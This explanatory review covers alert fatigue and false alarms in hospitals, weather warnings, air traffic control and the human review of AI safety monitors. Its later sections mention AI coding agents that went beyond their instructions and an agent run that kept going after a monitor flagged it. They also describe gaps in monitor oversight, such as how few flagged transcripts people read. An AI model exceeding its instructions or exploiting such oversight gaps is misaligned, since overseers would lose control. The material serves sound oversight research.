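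Many of the correct alarms needed no treatment. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment. The other 156 were nuisance alerts. The hospital could not turn the alarm off, because all 12 long episodes were life-threatening.

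Some of the load came from settings that staff could have changed. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days, roughly half for the high heart rate and half for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues suggest that raising the limit to 150 and making the rhythm alarm silent would have reduced the load.

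Alarm counts don't measure the time nurses spend on alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, repeats an estimate that responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. Applying that figure elsewhere would be unwise. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that studies measure nurses' digital workload too differently to justify a universal percentage of a shift. They recommend measuring time, mental effort, software alerts and bedside alarms separately.

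### Epic's sepsis models

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment saves lives. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would therefore have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. These figures imply that the model flagged almost a fifth of all stays.

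The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. Results for this first version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

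The model's alert load also changed with the mix of patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure how many alerts were correct, but they note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. A team can become overloaded even if the share of false alerts doesn't rise.

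Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 the company reported that 731 hospitals used it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own records. The ROC area was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset. At that setting, the number needed to evaluate depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert.

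| What counts as a correct alert | Precision | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged patient develops sepsis later in the stay | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| A score above the threshold, with sepsis within 12 hours | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| A score above the threshold, with sepsis within 4 hours | 2–4% | 24–69 |

The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient's score can exceed the threshold many times. If sepsis begins 20 hours after a high score, the patient counts as correctly flagged in the first row, but the score counts as a false alarm in the other two. The first row is useful to a ward that wants to put patients on a watch list, while the other two are more useful to a nurse who must go to the bedside for every alert, expecting imminent sepsis.

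The researchers also simulated a rule that silences further alerts on a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. It saves staff from reading repeated warnings about the same patient, though it could hide a real deterioration while alerts are silenced.

A number needed to evaluate of 30 may be acceptable. If each check takes two minutes, a nurse spends an hour for each case found, which may be a good use of time if it saves lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of various systems and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. The alerts may not be the cause, since hospitals that introduce them may also improve their care in other ways. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether Epic's new model reduces deaths.

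### What an override rate shows

The override rate is the share of alerts that people dismiss or act against. Researchers often cite a high rate as evidence of overload, but it doesn't show overload by itself, because people should dismiss most alerts if most are false. Reviewers who never made a mistake would override 92% of monitor A's alerts and 99% of monitor B's. For comparison, Alruwaili and colleagues report that clinicians override over 90% of warnings about drug interactions.

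Teams with the same override rate can also do very different work. Suppose two teams each review all 1,090 of monitor A's alerts and uphold 90.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts upheld | 90 | 45 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms upheld | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms dismissed | 1,000 | 955 |
| Override rate | 92% | 92% |

The careless team lets half of the harmful exchanges through and acts against 45 innocent users, but its override rate is identical.

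A low override rate doesn't rule out overload either. With 23 reviewers, 89% of monitor B's alerts are never opened. The reviewers might dismiss 99% of the alerts they open, but those dismissals would be only 11% of all the alerts B raised. The backlog and the unopened share measure the shortage of time much more directly.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) looked for evidence that overrides were justified in 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues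 conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

Records that patients had already received the drug are a strong reason to think that many of the overrides were right, but they aren't proof, because they don't show that the patients tolerated it. Prescribers overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the patient had received the drug before (98.9% and 98.8%). They overrode 98.5% even for allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions. If they were weighing each alert, these rates would probably differ more. They may have dismissed alerts by habit and usually been right because most alerts were irrelevant.

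The reasons prescribers give don't settle the question. The most common reason, at 43%, was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. But doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they expect false alerts and often select a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

An independent expert could provide better evidence by judging a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing what the first person decided. As with tests for false alarms, the sample has to be fairly large. Even if the expert found no mistakes in 300 dismissals, reviewers could still be wrongly dismissing ten of the 90 harmful exchanges that monitor A flags each day. A hospital can also check what happened to patients after each override, and whether they had taken the drug before without a reaction. The time an alert stayed open is useful too, because one second is too short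 to weigh a patient's allergy history.

To find out whether people dismiss correct alerts because they lack time, an evaluator needs to know how busy they were when they dismissed each one. Alruwaili and colleagues cite research in British general practice in which higher alert volumes went with higher override rates. But a system that raises more alerts may also raise more irrelevant ones, which people would be right to dismiss. Comparing responses to the same kind of alert in busy and quiet hours avoids this problem. If people dismiss correct alerts more often only when the queue is long, extra staff should help. If they dismiss them just as often in quiet hours, the company has to look for another cause.

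## Desensitisation: measuring how people stop responding

A reviewer who dismisses harmful exchanges even in quiet hours may have been desensitised by repeated alerts. In principle this could happen even if every alert were correct. People also dismiss alerts for three other reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Reason | Why the reviewer dismisses the alert | What should change the response |
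|---|---|---|
| Justified override | The reviewer has checked the case and found it harmless | Nothing |
| Overload | The reviewer has no time to check it | More reviewers or fewer alerts |
| Reasoned distrust | Earlier alerts of this kind were nearly always false | Evidence that the alerts have become more accurate |
| Desensitisation | The reviewer has seen so many alerts that this one barely registers | A break, or an alert that looks different |

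A click on "dismiss" looks the same in all four cases. Distrust and desensitisation are especially hard to separate, because someone who has seen thousands of false alarms has had both repeated exposure and good reason for doubt. An experimenter can separate them by raising the number of alerts while keeping the share of correct ones fixed, then changing that share while keeping the number fixed. Studies of working hospitals can rarely do either. Alruwaili and colleagues include high override rates in their definition of alert fatigue, so under that definition a high override rate isn't independent evidence that clinicians have stopped thinking about alerts.

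### Compliance and reliance

A monitor influences people both when it raises an alert and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer named these two effects *compliance* and *reliance*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. In the running example, reviewers comply when they open a flagged exchange and treat it as possibly harmful. The company relies on the monitor when it leaves unflagged exchanges unread.

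For a perfectly rational user, compliance would depend on precision. Reliance would depend on how often silence is correct:

$$\text{share of silences that are correct} = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f) + p(1-d)}$$

Monitor A has a precision of 8%, and 99.999% of its silences are correct. A rational user would doubt each alert but trust the silences almost completely. If users behaved this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

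Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other groups heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each flawed aid made 32 errors, and the students knew which kind to expect.

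| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alert | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Failures without an alert | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a correct alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms clearly damaged compliance. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as students with the perfect aid. They agreed with 93% of the correct alerts and only 35% of the false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge after each alert rather than ignoring the alert. Although their aid caught every failure, these students were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Misses did not damage compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its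 rare alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid.

Misses reduced reliance, since students who couldn't trust the aid's silence watched the gauge more and tracked the target less accurately. False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for the other two groups.

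The evidence for this second effect of false alarms is weaker. Each group had about eight students, so the gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. The false-alarm-prone aid also raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing for the next alert. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, and also that frequent alerts may be distracting or that obvious false alarms may make people distrust the whole aid. Other experiments have found that misses can reduce compliance too, so researchers disagree about how separate the two responses are.

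In the experiment, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student's answer was right, so students could learn about the aid's misses. The company's reviewers, by contrast, see the false alarms they open but never see the ten harmful exchanges a day that monitor A misses, so their opinion of the monitor will depend mostly on its false alarms.

### Response rates and delays over time

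The most direct way to look for desensitisation is to send people the same kind of alert repeatedly and record how often and how quickly they respond. In a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard, doctors received alerts to recruit patients for research, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Repetition may have desensitised the doctors, but they may also have learned which patients were unsuitable.

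Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no such decline. They used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York to track how often clinicians accepted six new reminders about recommended care. If clinicians became desensitised to a reminder, its acceptance rate should have peaked early and then fallen. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed that pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

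Six reminders are a small sample, and the test could also miss desensitisation that was already complete. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If those had made clinicians indifferent to reminders in general, their response to a new one would be weak from the first day and could not fall much further.

People also respond more often when alerts are more accurate. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called *probability matching*. Most of the rest responded to all the alarms or to none. This looks more like distrust than desensitisation, because the students adjusted to how reliable the alarms were.

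Probability matching is understandable but usually wasteful. If alerts look alike and take equal effort to check, a person should check all of them or none, depending on whether the chance of finding something justifies the effort. A team that matched its response rate to monitor A's 8% precision would open 8% of the alerts and find about seven of the 90 harmful exchanges. If a miss is worse than about 11 false alarms, the team should open every alert.

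Some missing responses aren't failures. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Slow responses are also ambiguous. The person may no longer care, or may be checking before acting, as the students with the false-alarm-prone aid were.

### Acceptance per additional alert

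Researchers can also compare people who receive many alerts with people who receive few. Ancker and colleagues did this with about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for every additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a difference.

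Ancker and colleagues conclude that these results fit overload, in which clinicians struggle to pick out useful alerts from many uninformative ones. They report finding no evidence of desensitisation. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the data allow other interpretations.

The 30% drop may reflect how much a clinician can do in one visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians acted on a fixed number of reminders however many appeared, going from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). Clinicians could be just as attentive as before and still accept a smaller share. Yearly visit counts wouldn't reveal this, because they mostly separate full-time clinicians from part-time ones and don't measure how rushed each visit was.

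The result for repeated reminders is also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of uninformative alerts and therefore of overload, but a repeat is also another exposure to the same message. Dismissals may cause repeats, rather than the reverse, because a reminder is more likely to come back if the clinician dismisses it than if the clinician acts on it. Clinicians dismissed 88% of the repeats of reminders they had first dismissed, compared with 52% for reminders they had first accepted.

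Drug alerts gave less information because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for a further fall.

### Eye tracking and brain imaging

A click records what someone did with an alert but not whether they read it. Eye tracking shows where people look and for how long. Functional MRI scans measure changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues used both methods to study *habituation*, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, in people who see computer security warnings. In an experiment published in 2015, people viewed the same warnings several times in a scanner. Activity in the visual areas of the brain dropped sharply at the second viewing, but less so if the warning kept changing its appearance. The group later followed people through a five-day working week and found that attention to the warnings declined with repetition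 and recovered at least partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed permission warnings when installing apps on their phones, but the decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

These experiments are better evidence for desensitisation than the hospital records. A new colour or layout doesn't make a warning more accurate or give the reader more time, so neither distrust nor overload easily explains why the change preserved the response. The scans alone would be less convincing, because the brain also responds less to a familiar face that a person still recognises, but the phone experiment shows that behaviour changed too.

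Eye movements can also show that people rely less on an aid. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying simulated drones with aids that were prone to false alarms or to misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges that the aid was supposed to monitor for them. More looking can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on where people look. A long look at an alert suggests attention, but frequent looks at the raw data while the aid is silent suggest that the person doesn't trust it.

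### Asking people about their own response

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) argue that alert fatigue is a state of mind that override rates and response times can't fully capture. They interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites. Some said they failed to notice alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further, and some found that interpreting alerts properly took too much effort.

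Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts on sight did not feel fatigued by them. Some who did feel fatigued were spending time and effort working out the right response. An attentive doctor could therefore score worse on a questionnaire that asked only about fatigue than a doctor who had stopped reading the alerts. Some quick dismissals were also harmless, because a glance was enough to make the doctor think about the problem.

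Interviews can reveal changes that a log probably wouldn't explain. Some doctors said that making an error or moving to a new role had broken their habit of clicking through alerts, and one said the habit returned after a long period in which nothing went wrong. But interviews can't count the alerts that nobody noticed, and 20 volunteers can't show how common each experience is.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

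Some of the newest evidence comes from software developers who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* later reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

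Like override rates, these approval rates don't prove that users are desensitised, because prompts appear for whole categories of command and most of those commands are safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they engage with some requests, but a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence because it included prompts that people should have rejected. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers blocked the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those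 who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

Desensitisation would explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may also have reached 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, which would have reduced this problem. Showing each tester several dangerous prompts would have let the vendor track the same person over time, though the first might have made testers suspicious of the rest.

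Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so desensitisation within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts. Others may have had little reason to care, since the vendor's test environment contained none of their own work. Developers might be more careful with a command that could delete their company's database, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many would stop it.

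Anthropic published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which it calls auto mode. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. In earlier internal tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic said at the time that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully, at least in a paid study.

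Users who tire of prompts can also turn them off, and the approval rate then no longer reflects their inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on continuous monitoring, describes hospital staff deliberately disabling or avoiding alarms because earlier experience had shown that the fatigue was unsustainable. Measures of desensitisation should therefore count the alerts that people have switched off as well as those they dismiss.

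A different remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic's sandboxing feature confines the agent to approved files and network connections and lets it work freely within those limits, which reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. If every dangerous command still triggered a prompt, dangerous commands would make up about six times as large a share of the remaining prompts. Anthropic says users pay less attention to each prompt as approvals accumulate, so fewer prompts should help. But the 84% figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

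### The "cry wolf" argument

Many designers worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore a real one, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The argument has several steps:

1. People find out that earlier alerts were false.
2. They conclude that the next alert is less likely to be correct.
3. They therefore respond less often or more slowly.
4. Their response to correct alerts suffers too, because they can't tell them from false ones in time.
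5. The lost or late response leads to harm that the alert could have prevented.

Laboratory work supports the middle of this chain. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose 1984 book *Cry Wolf* made the idea prominent in research, warned volunteers of a painful electric shock, cancelled the shock and then repeated the warning. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. His work measured fear rather than protective action, and a repeated threat might frighten people less even without a cancellation. The experiments by Bliss and Dixon are closer to practical behaviour because they measured responses, which became less frequent in one and slower in the other. But in a laboratory, the experimenter decides how easily people learn that an alarm was false and what they give up by responding.

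Outside the laboratory, people may not know how often alerts are false. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used four surveys with 4,162 responses to study tornado warnings in the southeastern United States. They report that about 75% of tornado warnings nationally are false alarms. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the share of false alarms did not correlate with the actual share in their county. The actual share also did not predict whether they would take protective action.

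In the surveys, people who believed that more of the warnings were false were more likely to say they would take shelter. This also contradicts the assumption that lower confidence in warnings leads to a weaker response. It may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Survey answers may also differ from what people do when a siren sounds.

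*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States where different shares of warnings had been false. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, after adjustment for other differences between the tornadoes. Deaths and injuries are the outcomes that matter most, but the study didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with more false alarms may also have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture, such as how many homes had a safe place to shelter.

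The surveys suggest that residents don't know how often local warnings are false and that the false share doesn't affect what they do, which makes it hard to explain why more of them would die where that share is higher. People might react to false alarms without being able to estimate how common they are, or the surveys might not reliably predict what people do in an emergency. The casualty study is a good reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously, but it doesn't establish that the effect caused the deaths.

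Even if the effect is real, reducing false alarms has a downside. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later adopted a higher threshold for issuing warnings. As a result, they raised fewer false alarms but were more likely to miss a tornado and gave residents less time to take cover.

Air traffic controllers seem to tolerate false alarms better. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five control centres. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore correct ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close together no more often. Many controllers had acted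 before the alert appeared.

A comparison of five centres could easily miss a modest effect. The alerts were also fairly accurate, with slightly more than half correct. Monitor A's reviewers face about eleven false alarms for every correct alert, so the controllers' results don't show that those reviewers would remain attentive.

### Why false alarms affect some people more than others

The difference between tornado warnings and air traffic control probably depends partly on how easily people can check an alert. A controller already has the radar picture in view and can often tell within seconds whether two aircraft are on course to meet. A family can't easily check whether a tornado will reach its street, and waiting to find out may be fatal. When checking is quick, people can doubt every alert and still catch the real ones. The students in Dixon's experiment also checked, but their gauge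 was so hard to read that checking slowed them down.

People may also be more likely to keep responding if they can see why an alert was false. An air traffic controller who knows that one aircraft is about to level off can understand why the software predicted a conflict and still take its next alert seriously. But people on the ground may see a tornado warning as a mistake if no tornado reaches them, even if one touched down a few miles away.

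Training and responsibility probably matter as well. Controllers practise for conflicts, and keeping aircraft apart is their job. They often act before the alert, so they depend on it less, and losing some trust in it does little harm. None of the studies varied the effort of checking, the visibility of causes and training separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. It warns that frequent false conflict alerts could cause a cry-wolf effect if they share a sound with other alarms. Controllers might then disregard alarms about different dangers. A distinct sound for the conflict alert would let them distrust only that alert.

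The company's reviewers have few of the controllers' advantages. They learn almost immediately that most alerts are false, each check takes ten minutes, and all the alerts arrive in one queue. The company could shorten the checks by highlighting the passage that triggered each alert, and put fraud and weapons alerts in separate queues so that false alarms in one don't make reviewers trust the other less.

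The company could also test its reviewers with planted harmful exchanges, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. Suppose it adds 100 a day to monitor A's 1,090 alerts, half at random points in the first hour of each shift and half at random points in the last hour. After four days it would have 200 early and 200 late results, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 80%. Each reviewer would see about four planted exchanges a day, so after several weeks the company could compare each person's early and late results.

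The planted exchanges would take about 17 hours a day to review, so the company would need two more full-time reviewers. They would also raise the share of harmful exchanges among the alerts from 8% to 16%, which might keep reviewers more attentive. If the company stopped planting them after the test, reviewers could become less careful than the results suggest.

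## Scoring the monitor and its reviewers together

A monitor's detection rate counts every alert on a harmful exchange as a catch, including alerts that a reviewer then dismisses. If the company stops harm only when a reviewer acts, it also needs the probability *a* that a reviewer acts on a correct alert:

$$\text{joint catches} = \text{harmful cases} \times d \times a$$

Suppose the company hires enough reviewers to open every alert from either monitor, so no alert goes unread for lack of time. Suppose also that reviewers act on 90% of monitor A's correct alerts but only 40% of monitor B's, because they have learned to expect B's alerts to be false, and that they act on 2% of false alarms from either monitor.

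| Per day | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Assumed chance that a reviewer acts on one | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Joint catches | 81 | about 40 |
| Joint misses | 19 | about 60 |
| Innocent users acted against | about 20 | about 200 |

Judged by the monitors' rates alone, B is better than A if a miss is worse than about 1,000 false alarms. With these reviewers, B finds less harm and raises more false alarms, so A is better however misses are weighed against false alarms. To match A's 81 catches, B would need reviewers to act on at least 82% of its correct alerts.

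The response probabilities are invented to illustrate the method, and the company would need to measure its own reviewers instead. It would also need to know how often they act on false alarms, because a reviewer who upholds every alert without reading it has a perfect *a*. If reviewers also lack time to open every alert, the product must be multiplied by the share of correct alerts they open. If 23 people opened 11% of B's alerts at random and acted on 40% of the correct ones they opened, B would yield about four catches a day.

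### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. They treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors that receive partly overlapping, noisy evidence. When the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Designers usually pick the threshold at which the alarm alone best balances detection and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best result for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm. They argued that designers could gain a lot by choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

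Adding a second detector may also help less than expected. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most a person can gain from an aid that gives only a yes-or-no answer. They describe each detector by *d*′ ("d-prime", not the detection rate *d*), the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases, in standard deviations. The table converts their results for a person with a *d*′ of 1 into the share of cases judged correctly when the thresholds are set to make the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal.

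| *d*′ of the aid | Better of the two alone | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 74% |
| 2 | 84% | 85% |

The pair gains most when the person and the aid are about equally good. Even then the gain is modest, and it requires the person to give the aid exactly the right weight. The pair can do worse than the person alone if the person trusts a poor aid too much, or worse than the aid alone if the person trusts an excellent aid too little.

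Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the aid make independent mistakes. If both tend to err on the same cases, combining them helps less. They also assume that the person sees every case, flagged or not, and so can find harm that the aid missed. The company's reviewers see only flagged exchanges, so they can remove false alarms but cannot raise the joint catch rate above the monitor's own detection rate.

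A monitor and its reviewer can perform better together when the monitor's threshold is lower, even though it raises more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, describes experiments in which student pilots performed a steering task while watching a display for aircraft that might come too close. In one experiment, the alerting aid missed 10 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. In another, with a lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second aid, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, so the researchers concluded that the extra false alarms were justified.

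However, more than half of the events in those experiments were conflicts, and even the second aid was right in 42 of its 58 alerts (72%). The result is a good reason not to assume that lower compliance always makes the pair worse, but it is weak evidence about monitor B, whose alerts are right 1% of the time.

### Measuring the response with planted cases

The company can measure *a* by planting exchanges it knows are harmful, as in the test for desensitisation. Its ordinary records aren't enough because they don't show which dismissed alerts were correct.

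Airports already do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners who spot the threat learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that the system also gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

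The company could put planted exchanges into the review queue, which would measure *a*, or into the traffic before it reaches the monitor, which would measure the joint catch rate *da*. The second test includes failures of the monitor and of any filter between the monitor and the reviewers. If the joint rate is low, the company also needs the first test to find out where cases were missed. With 200 planted cases in the queue and a response rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus four percentage points.

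*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the monitor's help. Comparing that figure with how many they catch with its help would show how much the monitor adds.

AI companies could apply the same test to the monitors that watch their AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose seeding flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. They write that testers have planted failures to measure what automated monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review those monitors' flags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code tested people who were using an agent, rather than people reviewing a monitor's flags.

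Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering and summarising. Even perfectly attentive reviewers would catch little if the filters removed most of the transcripts that contained real problems.

An evaluator also has to decide when a planted or real case counts as caught. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the agent could do damage in that time, the evaluator should count the case as caught only when someone stopped the run.

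### How rare targets lower detection

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there, look at fewer objects and raise fewer false alarms. They have in effect adopted a stricter threshold for reporting a target.

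The company's reviewers see only flagged exchanges, so the relevant prevalence for them is the monitor's precision. Harmful exchanges make up 8% of their queue with monitor A and 1% with monitor B. B's false alarms could therefore cause reviewers to miss a larger share of the harmful exchanges, even if they had plenty of time. This makes a lower *a* for B plausible, but it doesn't support the particular figure of 0.4. The experiments used images that people search in seconds, and the effect may be weaker for someone who spends ten minutes reading a conversation.

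Planted cases can reduce the effect, which is useful but complicates the measurement. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases help mainly by making the type of target they contain seem more common.

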